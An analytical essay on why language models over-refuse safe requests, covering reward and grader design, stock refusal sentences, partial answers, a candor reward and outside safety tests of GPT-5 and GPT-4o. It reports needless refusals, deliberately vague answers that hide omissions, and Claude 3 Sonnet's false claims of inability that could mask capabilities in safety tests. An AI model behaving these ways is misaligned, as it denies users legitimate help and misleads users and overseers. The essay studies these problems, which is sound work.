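A grader's mistakes can raise the average score of a needless refusal even if the developer sets that score at 0. Suppose a helpful answer should earn 1, but the grader swaps the two scores a third of the time, roughly the smallest grader's error rate on safe requests. The helpful answer then earns 0.67 on average and the needless refusal 0.33. If the grader swaps the scores on only 5% of harmful requests, the break-even probability falls from 50% to about 27%. With the largest grader's error rates, it is 49%. This calculation is only a rough guide because some of the flawed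 answers in the real test were not refusals.

The style results fit this explanation. Models trained with the smallest grader wrote hard refusals in good style, apparently because the reward mostly encouraged refusing. Models trained with mid-sized graders refused less often but in a worse style, and only the largest grader produced both good style and few needless refusals. A developer who looked only at responses to harmful requests could have mistaken the smallest grader for a good one.

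### The stock sentence at the start of a refusal

A model can also learn to refuse too much from training that uses no reward. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) suspected that the cause was the stock sentence that opens most refusals, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request." If this sentence follows every request that mentions killing or shooting, a model may learn to associate it with those words rather than with the user's intent.

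The four fine-tuned models were base models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, not yet trained as assistants. The training data combined 1,024 ordinary instructions with 256 safety examples. A larger model rewrote the safety examples so that each version contained only the stock sentence, only the reason for refusing, or both. The requests and training settings stayed the same across versions.

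The table gives results for two of the models. The safe questions come from XSTest, and the harmful requests from a test called MaliciousInstruct.

| Safety examples contain | Llama-3.1-8B answers safe questions | Llama-3.1-8B answers harmful requests | Mistral-7B answers safe questions | Mistral-7B answers harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
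| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |

Removing the stock sentence led Llama to answer 32 percentage points more of the safe questions, and Mistral 26 points more. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both the stock sentence and the reasons refused, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons alone warned that doing so would be illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions, without first announcing that it was refusing.

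The position of the sentence mattered too. Llama answered 60% of the safe questions when the sentence came at the end of the refusal and 39% when it came at the beginning. For Mistral, the figures were 60% and 49%. The content of the examples was almost the same, so the sentence seems to cause more over-refusal when it comes before the model has written anything about the request. Llama also answered more of the safe questions when the reasons named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, than when they used a generic phrase like "this kind of behavior" (80% compared with 66%).

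These changes slightly reduced safety on direct requests, as the table shows. On four tests that included attempts to get around the training, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as models trained on both parts. Llama gave in 20% of the time with reasons alone and 21% with both parts, while Mistral gave in 15% and 16% of the time.

This is good evidence that the wording of example refusals can cause over-refusal, since Kim and Kim changed little else. But their models over-refused far more often than recent commercial models do, and the training data had no special set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Such questions might have taught the models to answer despite the alarming words, even if the example refusals still used the stock sentence.

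The result may still matter for rewards, because training can favor the kind of sentence that caused problems in Kim and Kim's experiment. Under Rule-Based Rewards, an ideal hard refusal must contain both an apology and a statement that the model can't comply. A grader that checks only for harm gives that stock sentence no advantage over a refusal that explains itself. Requiring the sentence might therefore cause more over-refusal, even if both graders give correct refusals full marks. Nobody has tested this with reinforcement learning.

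### When learning to refuse spreads

Stock refusal sentences may do harm because they make different refusal examples change the model in similar ways. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied gradients, the directions in which training examples change the model's parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests paired with refusals had very similar gradients, so their effects added up. The gradients for ordinary requests paired with helpful answers varied more.

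For a safe question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the researchers measured the model's preference for refusing by the margin

$$m = \ln P(\text{refusal}) - \ln P(\text{helpful answer})$$

A small training step on harmful requests changes this margin by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ g_{\text{harmful}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and the angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. The vector $g_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average gradient for refusing harmful requests, while $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for refusing and answering the Python question. If learning to refuse a question about killing a person changes the parameters in much the same way as learning to refuse the Python question would, the expression is positive. The model then becomes more likely to refuse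 the Python question, even though every label in the training data is correct.

The GOAL method finds the ten directions that account for most of the harmful requests' gradients. When the model trains on a safe question that sounds dangerous, GOAL removes the part of the update that lies along those directions. It also trains the model to keep its internal representations of such questions apart from those of harmful requests.

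The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on 500 examples: 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 safe ones that models often refuse. The table shows the share of safe requests that each model answered.

| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | XSTest | 69.8% | 80.9% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-7B | OR-Bench, hard subset | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |
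| Llama-2-7B | XSTest | 80.0% | 89.8% | 95.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | OR-Bench, hard subset | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | XSTest | 75.1% | 89.8% | 92.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | OR-Bench, hard subset | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |

Safety on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, was within a percentage point of the result for ordinary fine-tuning. The Gemma result on OR-Bench is the best evidence for interference. The training data included helpful answers to questions of this kind, yet after ordinary fine-tuning the model answered fewer of them. On the two Llama models, however, ordinary fine-tuning on a hundred well-chosen examples accounted for most of the improvement on OR-Bench, and GOAL's additional steps accounted for the rest.

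GOAL also doesn't test the proposed cause directly. It leaves the gradients from harmful requests alone, since weakening them could make the model less safe, so their pull toward refusal remains. It changes only the updates from the safe questions. This change alone raised the share of hard OR-Bench questions the models answered by 6 to 11 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, and separating the representations alone raised it by 3 to 7 points. Both improvements are consistent with interference, but they don't show how much of the original over-refusal it caused. The models are also old, and they already refused too much before the experiment.

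Like Kim and Kim, Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so no refusal earned a reward. In reinforcement learning, each answer's advantage multiplies its gradient, so a larger advantage for correct refusals would push the model harder toward refusing safe requests too. But a higher refusal score doesn't necessarily produce a larger advantage, because when a group contains only two different rewards, GRPO's advantages don't depend on the gap between them. Interference would then depend more on how many harmful requests the training data contains, and on how many of those still produce both refusals and compliant answers.

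Interference could also explain why the first reward model of Mu and colleagues had such an extreme effect. The reward pushed the model strongly toward refusing harmful requests, but it scored refusals and helpful answers to safe requests almost the same, so it did little to discourage needless refusals. If so, the high score for needless refusals mattered mainly because it let the habit of refusing harmful requests spread to safe ones.

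### Reasoning that doesn't change the answer

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* argues that when models reason before they answer, they often just confirm a decision they have already made, even though reasoning should let them avoid some of these mistakes by considering what the user probably wants. The researchers gave four open models 1,000 harmful requests. Most of the time, the models never considered the dangerous reading in any depth. When they did, their answers tended to become less safe. A model whose answers become less safe when it thinks about a risk has reason to refuse as soon as it notices one.

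The test used only clearly harmful requests, as the researchers acknowledge, so it doesn't show that shallow reasoning causes needless refusals. Their training experiment is more relevant. Its method, SEAR, rewards the reasoning and the final answer separately on harmful requests. Broadly, it rewards reasoning that examines the risky readings of a request instead of avoiding them, and answers that are safe. On harmless requests, it rewards helpfulness.

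The researchers trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same data, starting model and scoring tools. They trained each version four times and averaged the resulting parameters. The combined score below runs from 0 to 1 and covers resistance to attacks and willingness to answer safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Training reward on harmful requests | Combined score |
|---|---|
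| Answer only | 0.892 |
| Reasoning and answer, added together | 0.910 |
| Reasoning and answer, scored separately | 0.930 |

A 7-billion-parameter TARS model scored 0.909. All three versions in the table use the same safety score for the final answer, which gives a correct refusal close to full marks, so a change in that score can't explain the differences between them. How the model reasons before it refuses seems to matter too, or at least how precisely the reward separates reasoning from answering.

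The size of the effect on over-refusal is hard to judge from the combined score, which is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared rates). A model that resisted every attack but answered only 85% of the safe questions would score 0.928, nearly the same as a model with 93% on both. A model that refused everything would still score 0.707. Some of SEAR's lead could therefore come from better resistance to attacks.

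The researchers acknowledge that other ways of exploring a request might reduce over-refusal better than focusing on its most dangerous reading. The method also produces reasoning that may contain harmful material, which a developer would have to keep from users.

### How to isolate the refusal score

A clean test would vary only the reward for needless refusals. Every run would start from the same model and use the same requests, grader and algorithm. Helpful answers and correct refusals would always earn 1 and harmful answers 0, while needless refusals would earn between 0 and 0.9, depending on the run. As that reward rose from 0 to 0.9, the break-even probability of harm, above which refusing has the higher expected reward, would fall from 50% to 9%.

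A separate set of runs would vary the reward for correct refusals and keep the reward for needless refusals at 0. Raising the reward for correct refusals from 0.5 to 1 lowers the break-even probability from 67% to 50%. This should make the model refuse more ambiguous requests but have little effect on XSTest's plainly safe questions. If the model also refused more of the plainly safe questions, that would point to interference, because under the formula, refusing a request that the model knows is safe doesn't increase its expected reward.

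A test that used only GRPO could miss any effect of the refusal's score, because GRPO often cancels out the size of the gap between two rewards. The test would also need an algorithm that preserves the size of the gap, such as Dr. GRPO, and a grader whose helpfulness scores vary as much as they do in real training.

Each set-up would need several runs, since results often differ by a few percentage points from one run to the next. The researchers could then add the other possible causes one at a time: more harmful requests, a weaker grader, or example refusals that all begin with the same sentence. If scoring needless refusals at 0.9 caused over-refusal only in combination with one of these, developers could fix the problem without changing the score.

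Abstain-R1 ran a simpler version of this test on factual questions, where a larger penalty for declining answerable ones led to fewer needless refusals. The score for needless refusals therefore probably matters in safety training too. However, factual questions have reference answers, so the experiment avoided most of the grading errors that affect safety training.

### Over-refusal in late 2026

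A Stanford database with results for 81 models lists XSTest, the older test by Röttger and colleagues, as saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models well. It can still reveal damage in an experiment, as it did for Kim and Kim's small models, but a good score is weak evidence that a new model handles difficult requests properly.

Developers report results from different tests, so their figures are hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra rarely refuses the benign biology requests in OpenAI's test, while Reflection's Beam refuses harmless requests more often in a broader test. The difficulty of the requests could explain this gap as much as the models' training.

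The independent tester Artificial Analysis introduced a common measure, the Safety Index, on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public tests, including a version of OR-Bench, with the company's own test, which uses common techniques for getting around refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm, and it launched with results for 56 models.

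The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas where the right response depends on judgment or context, such as bias and data privacy, though the company plans to add some of them later. The firework question would fit the index poorly because display crews have a good reason to ask it.

The results also can't show how well a developer set its rewards. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety classifiers. A proprietary model's refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the model's training.

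The index's single score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The company justifies the extra weight by citing the seriousness of the harms. The weights can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones, while another refuses 93% and answers 97%. The table uses invented weights.

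| Weight on refusals | Cautious model | More helpful model | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| 75% | 95.5 | 94.0 | 75.0 |

A developer who chooses rewards for refusals makes the same kind of decision. If an index gives refusals a weight of $w$ and contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that is unsure about a request improves its expected score by refusing when

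$$pw > (1-p)(1-w)$$

which simplifies to $p > 1-w$. Equal weights give a break-even probability of 50%, and a weight of 75% on refusals lowers it to 25%. A developer who trained a model to do well on the second version would get a more cautious model, and the over-refusal that came with it would raise the model's rank as long as it bought enough additional refusals of harmful requests.

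## Is a partial answer a good middle course or an evasion?

A developer can lower a model's measured over-refusal rate by training it to give vague answers, since XSTest can count a vague answer as full compliance. Partial answers are therefore worth rewarding only if the grader can distinguish them from evasive hedging, which can look very similar.

Suppose someone asks how display crews set off fireworks from a distance and which electrical settings they use. Here are two possible answers:

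| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Open partial answer | Crews use a commercial firing system, stand behind a safety line and arm the system only when the area is clear. I'm leaving out the electrical settings. The manufacturer's manual gives them, and a licensed operator can check your plan. |
| Hidden partial answer | Crews use a commercial firing system, stand behind a safety line and arm the system only when the area is clear. The right settings depend on the equipment, the site and many other factors, so careful planning is essential. |

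Both answers contain the same safe information and leave out the same figures. A reader of the first answer learns that the model is withholding the settings and where to find them. A reader of the second might conclude that no standard settings exist, or that the model lacks the information. A grader that checks only for harm passes both answers, and one that checks for helpfulness may score the second higher because it doesn't acknowledge that it is incomplete.

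### Evasive answers in Anthropic's early assistants

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in 2022. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models on crowdworkers' comparisons of answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published later that year, reported that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. A reply like "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so it is hard to beat when crowdworkers judge only harmlessness.

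*Constitutional AI* aimed to train an assistant that engages with a harmful request and explains its objections. The model criticized and revised its own answers using a list of written principles, and then a model, instead of crowdworkers, compared answers for harmlessness. When people compared the finished models, Anthropic told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

In these papers, "evasive" responses include flat refusals, which at least make it clear that the model isn't helping. An explained objection is more useful, but it may not answer any part of the question. A partial answer addresses some of the question, but it can leave the user unaware that anything is missing.

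### How users rated five kinds of response

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot answers. They prepared 45 neutral-sounding questions, each with a benign and a malicious motive, and used 20 of them in the user study. One question was how to make a fire without matches, either for a camping trip or for destroying evidence of a crime.

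Each participant used four chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous topics, privacy and false information. They asked each chatbot two questions, one with each kind of motive. The chatbot gave a full answer to one question and one of four kinds of refusal to the other. This produced 3,840 ratings, half of them for full answers and about 480 for each kind of refusal.

| Response strategy | Does it say it is declining? | What else the user gets |
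|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Yes | Nothing |
| Explained refusal | Yes | The reason |
| Redirection | Yes | Information on a related, safer topic |
| Partial compliance | No | General information, deliberately vague |
| Full compliance | Does not decline | A complete, specific answer |

Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency, frustration and several other qualities. All four kinds of refusal did worse than full compliance, and direct refusals did worst. On every positive measure, partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between, with explained refusals doing slightly better.

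Ratings depended mostly on how well the answer matched what the participant expected, and hardly at all on the participant's assigned motive. Participants liked full answers even when they were playing someone with a harmful purpose. A reward based on user satisfaction alone would therefore favor helping the person who wants to burn evidence. Participants assigned malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, especially to partial compliance, although it remained the best-rated kind.

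### What the ratings leave open

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a general approach to designing safe assistants. But they define it as an answer that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and in which the assistant never says it is declining. They call the effect "an illusion of compliance". Such an answer is much closer to the hidden answer about fireworks than to the open one.

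None of the five strategies was an open partial answer. Redirection comes closest, but after declining, it gives information about a related topic. Partial compliance may have done better because it stayed on the user's question or because it contained no refusal. If staying on the question was the reason, an open partial answer should do almost as well. Researchers could test this by adding a sixth strategy that uses the same text as partial compliance plus one sentence naming what it leaves out.

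The transparency ratings show a problem with relying on users' opinions here. Participants rated the vague answers as more transparent than direct refusals, although a direct refusal is open about not helping. They noticed that the vague answers complied less than the full ones, but a reader can notice that without knowing that the model deliberately held something back.

The set-up may also have favored vague answers. GPT-4o wrote all the responses in advance, and each exchange ended after one reply, so nobody could ask a follow-up question and get another vague answer. Participants were role-playing, so they didn't have to use the information they received. Zheng and colleagues also screened every response for harmful content, including the full answers given to people with malicious motives. The study therefore measures how people react to partial answers, but not how safe they are when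 the missing details are dangerous.

### Why reward models may rank vague answers low

Zheng and colleagues then tested how nine language models respond when they aren't told which strategy to use. They used their own 45 questions and 440 others that sound harmful but can be innocent in the right context. The models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal, including when the prompt gave a malicious motive. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used the most direct refusals, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred redirection. All nine models predate GPT-5, whose training examples included a separate mode for partial answers, so newer models may behave differently.

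The researchers also scored the five kinds of response with five public reward models and with GPT-4o acting as a judge. These models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusal strategies, and several ranked direct refusals highest when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such rewards steer models away from the refusals users prefer.

The reward models tended to favor full and partial compliance for neutral questions with a benign motive, but switched to direct and explained refusals when the motive was malicious. For harmful-sounding questions, two of the six models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive.

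A low score for partial compliance may also be reasonable, given how the study defines it. A deliberately vague answer to a harmless question is a poor answer, and a clear refusal is a safer reply to someone who has stated a harmful purpose. The scores don't show whether the reward models detected the concealment, penalized the vagueness or scored familiar kinds of refusal higher. If developers raised the reward for this whole category, they would reward the concealment along with the useful general information.

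### Who loses when the omission is hidden

A fireworks crew can't set up its equipment from a general account of how firing systems work. If the crew knows the answer leaves out the settings, it can call the manufacturer. Otherwise it may keep rewording the question or, worse, guess. An experienced operator would probably notice the gap, but a volunteer at a village fair might not.

There is also a case for hiding the omission. Telling a bomb builder what was left out could show them which detail matters and invite an argument about whether the model should provide it. An open refusal can be unpleasant to read, and Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that people use vague, partial replies to avoid straining a relationship.

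A bomb builder who asked for exact specifications will notice that the answer leaves them out. The people most likely to miss the omission are those who know least about the subject, and many of them will have ordinary reasons for asking. The argument for hiding an omission is stronger when naming the missing part would itself reveal something dangerous, such as which step in a process is the hardest. In that case, the model can say that it is leaving out technical details without listing them.

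Hidden omissions can mislead developers as well as users. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes older Claude models that gave false excuses for not helping. Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat using text characters and drew one, but when asked about a bomb, it said it had no ability to draw. Researchers tried pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, and in about three quarters of them the model said it could draw only the pleasant one. In no pair did it say it could draw only the unpleasant one.

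The researchers selected the published examples and make no claim about how common the behavior is or what causes it. They point out that a model that understates its abilities could appear to lack a dangerous capability during a safety test. Rewarding convincing vagueness might strengthen the same habit, because the model would get more reward for appearing unable to give the missing details than for openly refusing to give them.

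### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies' published rules favor openly partial answers. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". They warn that users may go without useful information or support, and businesses without help on legitimate tasks. A needless refusal is therefore a failure even if it causes no harm.

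The constitution also criticizes helping with "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should either do that part as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It can keep its reasons private if that seems prudent, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". These passages differ on whether Claude must tell the user why, but the hidden answer about fireworks would be a fault under both. Askell and Carlsmith also consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone.

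Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that has to hold something back should usually "briefly explain why it cannot provide a full answer" and then give as much permissible help as possible. In one example, the developer of a library app has told the assistant to print any book on request, and a user asks for the full text of a children's story. In the recommended answer, the assistant says it can't provide the full text and offers a summary, a list of characters or an analysis of the themes. When a user states an illicit purpose, the model should simply refuse.

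OpenAI also tells models to avoid excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". Both pieces of advice have the lowest level of authority in the document, so a company that builds a product on the model can override them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company adopted this style of refusal in September 2025 and expected it to make responses "more helpful and transparent". In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

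Whether a model follows such rules depends partly on whether its training reward reflects them. OpenAI's formula for GPT-5 can reward explaining a refusal, as a form of indirect helpfulness. But it uses a single helpfulness score, which can also be high for an answer that gives useful general information without mentioning what it leaves out.

### A reward for saying what is missing

Other rewards have the same gap. The moderation tool in TARS gives the maximum score to any harmless response to a harmful request, however vague the response is. Beacon scores honesty separately from usefulness, but only on harmless requests. A developer who wants openly partial answers to dual-use questions therefore has to add a term that rewards them.

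Even a slight preference for partial answers that hide what they omit can matter under GRPO, which ignores the size of the gap when a group contains only two different rewards. If two answers that disclose their omissions score 0.60, and two that hide them score 0.62 because the grader rates them as slightly smoother, training discourages the open answers as strongly as if they had scored far lower.

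One remedy is to have the grader also check whether the response omits something the user asked for and whether it says so. The candor score $c$ is 0 if the response omits something without saying so and 1 otherwise. Complete answers must also score 1, because if only stated omissions earned credit, a model could gain by leaving out part of a harmless answer and then mentioning it.

The developer then has to combine candor with the safety score $s$ and a score $h$ for substance, meaning how much useful help the response contains. One option halves the reward of any answer that hides an omission:

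$$r = s \times h \times \frac{1+c}{2}$$

Another gives candor a fixed share of the reward:

$$r = s \times (0.8h + 0.2c)$$

The table compares both with the product of safety and substance alone. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Safety | Substance | Candor | No candor term | Halved if hidden | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Open partial answer | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
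| Hidden partial answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Mostly padding | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Hard refusal | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Both formulas score the open partial answer above the hidden one, but they score refusals differently. When candor is a fixed share of the reward, a hard refusal's score rises from 0.05 to 0.24, because it is perfectly open about not helping. This also makes the model readier to refuse. If a full answer can only be perfectly safe or a severe violation, refusing scores higher on average once the chance of a violation passes 76%, instead of 95%.

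Halving the reward leaves the refusal at 0.05, but the answer that is mostly padding still scores slightly higher. Letting hidden answers keep only a quarter of their reward would bring the padded answer down to 0.04. A separate deduction for padding would also help. The grader could look for sentences that would fit almost any question, such as "the right settings depend on many factors". It would have to avoid penalizing real uncertainty, since a user who reads "I don't know your local rules" learns what to check.

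A hidden omission is harder to detect than to score. A grader that sees only one short answer can't easily tell whether the model withheld a detail or didn't know it. The grader could compare the answer with a more complete one, much as Anthropic's test for Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses another model to find the most helpful safe response. For dangerous topics, it would be safer to give the grader a list of the points a complete answer would cover than the complete answer itself.

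A reasoning model's private notes might show that it decided to leave out the settings. But if the reward penalized it for those notes, the model might learn to stop writing down such decisions while still withholding the information.

A model could also learn to end every reply with "I've left out some details", so the grader should give credit only for an omission that is real and specific. In Kim and Kim's experiment with example refusals, models trained on reasons alone refused fewer safe questions, which is another reason not to reward a stock phrase.

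A good test would train two models from the same starting point, with the same requests and graders, and add the candor term for only one. Users would then read the answers and judge whether the model had held something back. Their accuracy would be a better measure than their satisfaction, because the transparency ratings in Zheng and colleagues' study suggest that people can be quite satisfied with an answer that hides an omission.

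### Refusing first, then offering an alternative

An open refusal can also come with useful help. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and adds a safe alternative. The method changes the model's internal activity while the model writes, without using a reward or changing the model's parameters.

The method uses two directions in this activity. The researchers found the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. They found the alternative direction by comparing bare refusals with refusals that gave a reason and suggested something safe, then removed its overlap with the refusal direction. To avoid affecting ordinary requests, ALTSTEER intervenes only when the model's activity on a request already points toward refusing.

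The strength of each direction changes as the answer gets longer. For the Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, the strengths at token $i$ are

$$\lambda_{\text{refuse}} = 1.5\left(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{i}{512}}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alternative}} = 1+\sqrt{\tfrac{i}{512}}$$

The refusal direction is stronger at the start, the two are equal after about 20 tokens, and by token 128 the alternative direction is twice as strong. This pushes the model to decline in its first sentence and then offer something useful.

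Kwon and colleagues tested the method on four sets of harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1 as shares of all responses. The last column is calculated from the reported rates.

| Steering | Offers an alternative | Offers one and is safe | Offers one but is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 22.4% | about 2% |
| Refusal direction only | 24.4% | 23.0% | about 1% |
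| Alternative direction only | 66.6% | 50.0% | about 17% |
| Both | 74.6% | 61.1% | about 13% |

Steering in both directions nearly tripled the share of responses with a safe alternative, and the model still answered 93.6% of XSTest's safe questions, the same as before steering. The method made little difference to a Qwen2.5 model that already offered alternatives about 90% of the time. That model's share of safe alternatives fell from 84.3% to 83.1%.

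The alternatives were not partial answers to the harmful requests, so these results don't show how well an open partial answer would work. But they suggest that an explicit refusal needn't make the rest of a response less useful. On Llama-3.1, adding the refusal direction to the alternative direction produced more alternatives and fewer unsafe ones. Unsafe responses with an alternative were still about six times as common as without steering, because the model's responses to harmful requests now contained much more content.

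## Does scoring outputs let more harm through?

Critics of safe-completion training worry that partial answers could give attackers harmful details that a bare refusal would withhold. They reason that the reward pulls answers toward the limit of what the policy allows, and that graders make mistakes near that limit.

### How close to the limit a model should go

OpenAI's formula multiplies helpfulness by safety, so among answers the safety model rates fully safe, the most helpful one gets the highest reward. For the firework question, each extra detail about how crews work adds to the reward until the safety score starts to fall. If the reward measured only safety, adding those details would not raise it.

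But when a model can't predict its exact grade, training favors answers that stay below the policy's limit. Suppose the detail in an answer runs from 0 to 100, helpfulness rises in proportion, and the limit is 50. With a perfect grader, the answer with the highest reward is at exactly 50. If the grader instead makes random errors, the average safety score might fall steadily from 1 at a detail of 40 to 0 at 60. An answer at 50 then earns 0.5 for helpfulness times 0.5 for safety, or 0.25 on average. An answer at 40 earns 0.40, the highest possible reward, so training favors stopping ten points below the limit.

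This protection works only against errors that the model can't predict. If the grader regularly misses one kind of harmful content, training pushes the model toward that kind. The developer can leave a margin by setting the limit at 50 when real harm begins at 70, but this makes the model less helpful. Some topics also leave no room for a margin because even a small detail is dangerous.

The comparison with a refusal can also mislead, because a model trained to refuse doesn't refuse every risky request. Suppose it gets 100 dual-use questions, refuses 80 and gives harmful full answers to 20. Another model partially answers all 100, and 30 of its answers contain a harmful detail. The second model makes more mistakes, but it does more harm only if those 30 answers are, on average, more than two thirds as harmful as a full answer. Yuan and colleagues found fewer and milder failures on dual-use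 prompts in their own tests.

The worry is stronger for openly malicious requests. A model with refusal training usually refuses those, so a harmful detail that slips into a longer reply is harm that a refusal would have avoided.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on self-harm and eating disorders

The best-known outside criticism came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, in October 2025. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and to GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

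| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 52 of 120 (43%) | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| Responses that encouraged the user to continue | 9% | 99% |

GPT-5 often put warnings next to the risky content. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* gives examples of requests that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 helped with, including one for a fictional suicide note to the user's parents. CCDH blamed the training method. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH called safe-completion less effective at preventing unsafe outputs than the earlier refusal system.

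OpenAI replied that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had tested GPT-5 through the programming interface, which has fewer safeguards than ChatGPT, and that the results didn't reflect improvements from early October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The objection about the interface is only a partial defense, because CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* also documents harmful answers that ChatGPT gave to a teenager's account.

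The gap of 11 harmful responses could be chance. If the two sets of responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in GPT-5's favor to 22 points against it. Knowing how often the models differed on the same prompt would allow a sharper test. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's earlier *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), 53% of 1,200 responses from GPT-4o were harmful, the same rate as GPT-5's in October. GPT-4o's two results are therefore as far apart as the two models are, which is another reason for caution, though the prompts and the version of the model may have differed.

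Even if the difference were certain, it wouldn't show that the reward caused it, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much besides their safety training. CCDH also used its own definition of harm, so a response such as a fictional suicide note could satisfy OpenAI's policy and still count as harmful. In that case the fault would be in what OpenAI's policy allows, and a model trained to refuse under the same policy could have written the note too.

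The difference in encouragement is far too large to be due to chance. Safe-completion may have contributed, because the helpfulness score can reward offers of further help, but OpenAI could also have trained GPT-5 for unrelated reasons to end its replies with an offer.

### Outside tests from 2026

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) covers *Safety Not Found*, a later CCDH study. The researchers set up four ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds in different countries. Of 120 initial prompts, 41% received harmful responses. When the researchers reworded the prompts that had received safe responses, about 70% of those received harmful ones, raising the total to 82%. CCDH counted a response as harmful if it contained enabling information, even if it also included a warning or crisis resources.

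The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers in August 2026. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse in the new mode. OpenAI disputed the findings (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

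ChatGPT failed often in these tests, on topics where failure is serious. Neither test included a model with refusal training, so the results don't show whether such training would reduce the failures. Common Sense Media (2025) found that Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, as well as ChatGPT, failed to recognize signs of mental health conditions in young people, although their handling of explicit self-harm content had improved. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (November 2026) reported that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing. An initial refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will withhold the information.

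An outside comparison by Agarwal and colleagues favors GPT-5 over GPT-4o. They ran both models on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for agents, without safety instructions or a special way to refuse. They recorded no refusals from either model, but the average harm score was 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.31 for GPT-4o. Like CCDH's comparison, this one can't isolate the effect of the reward.

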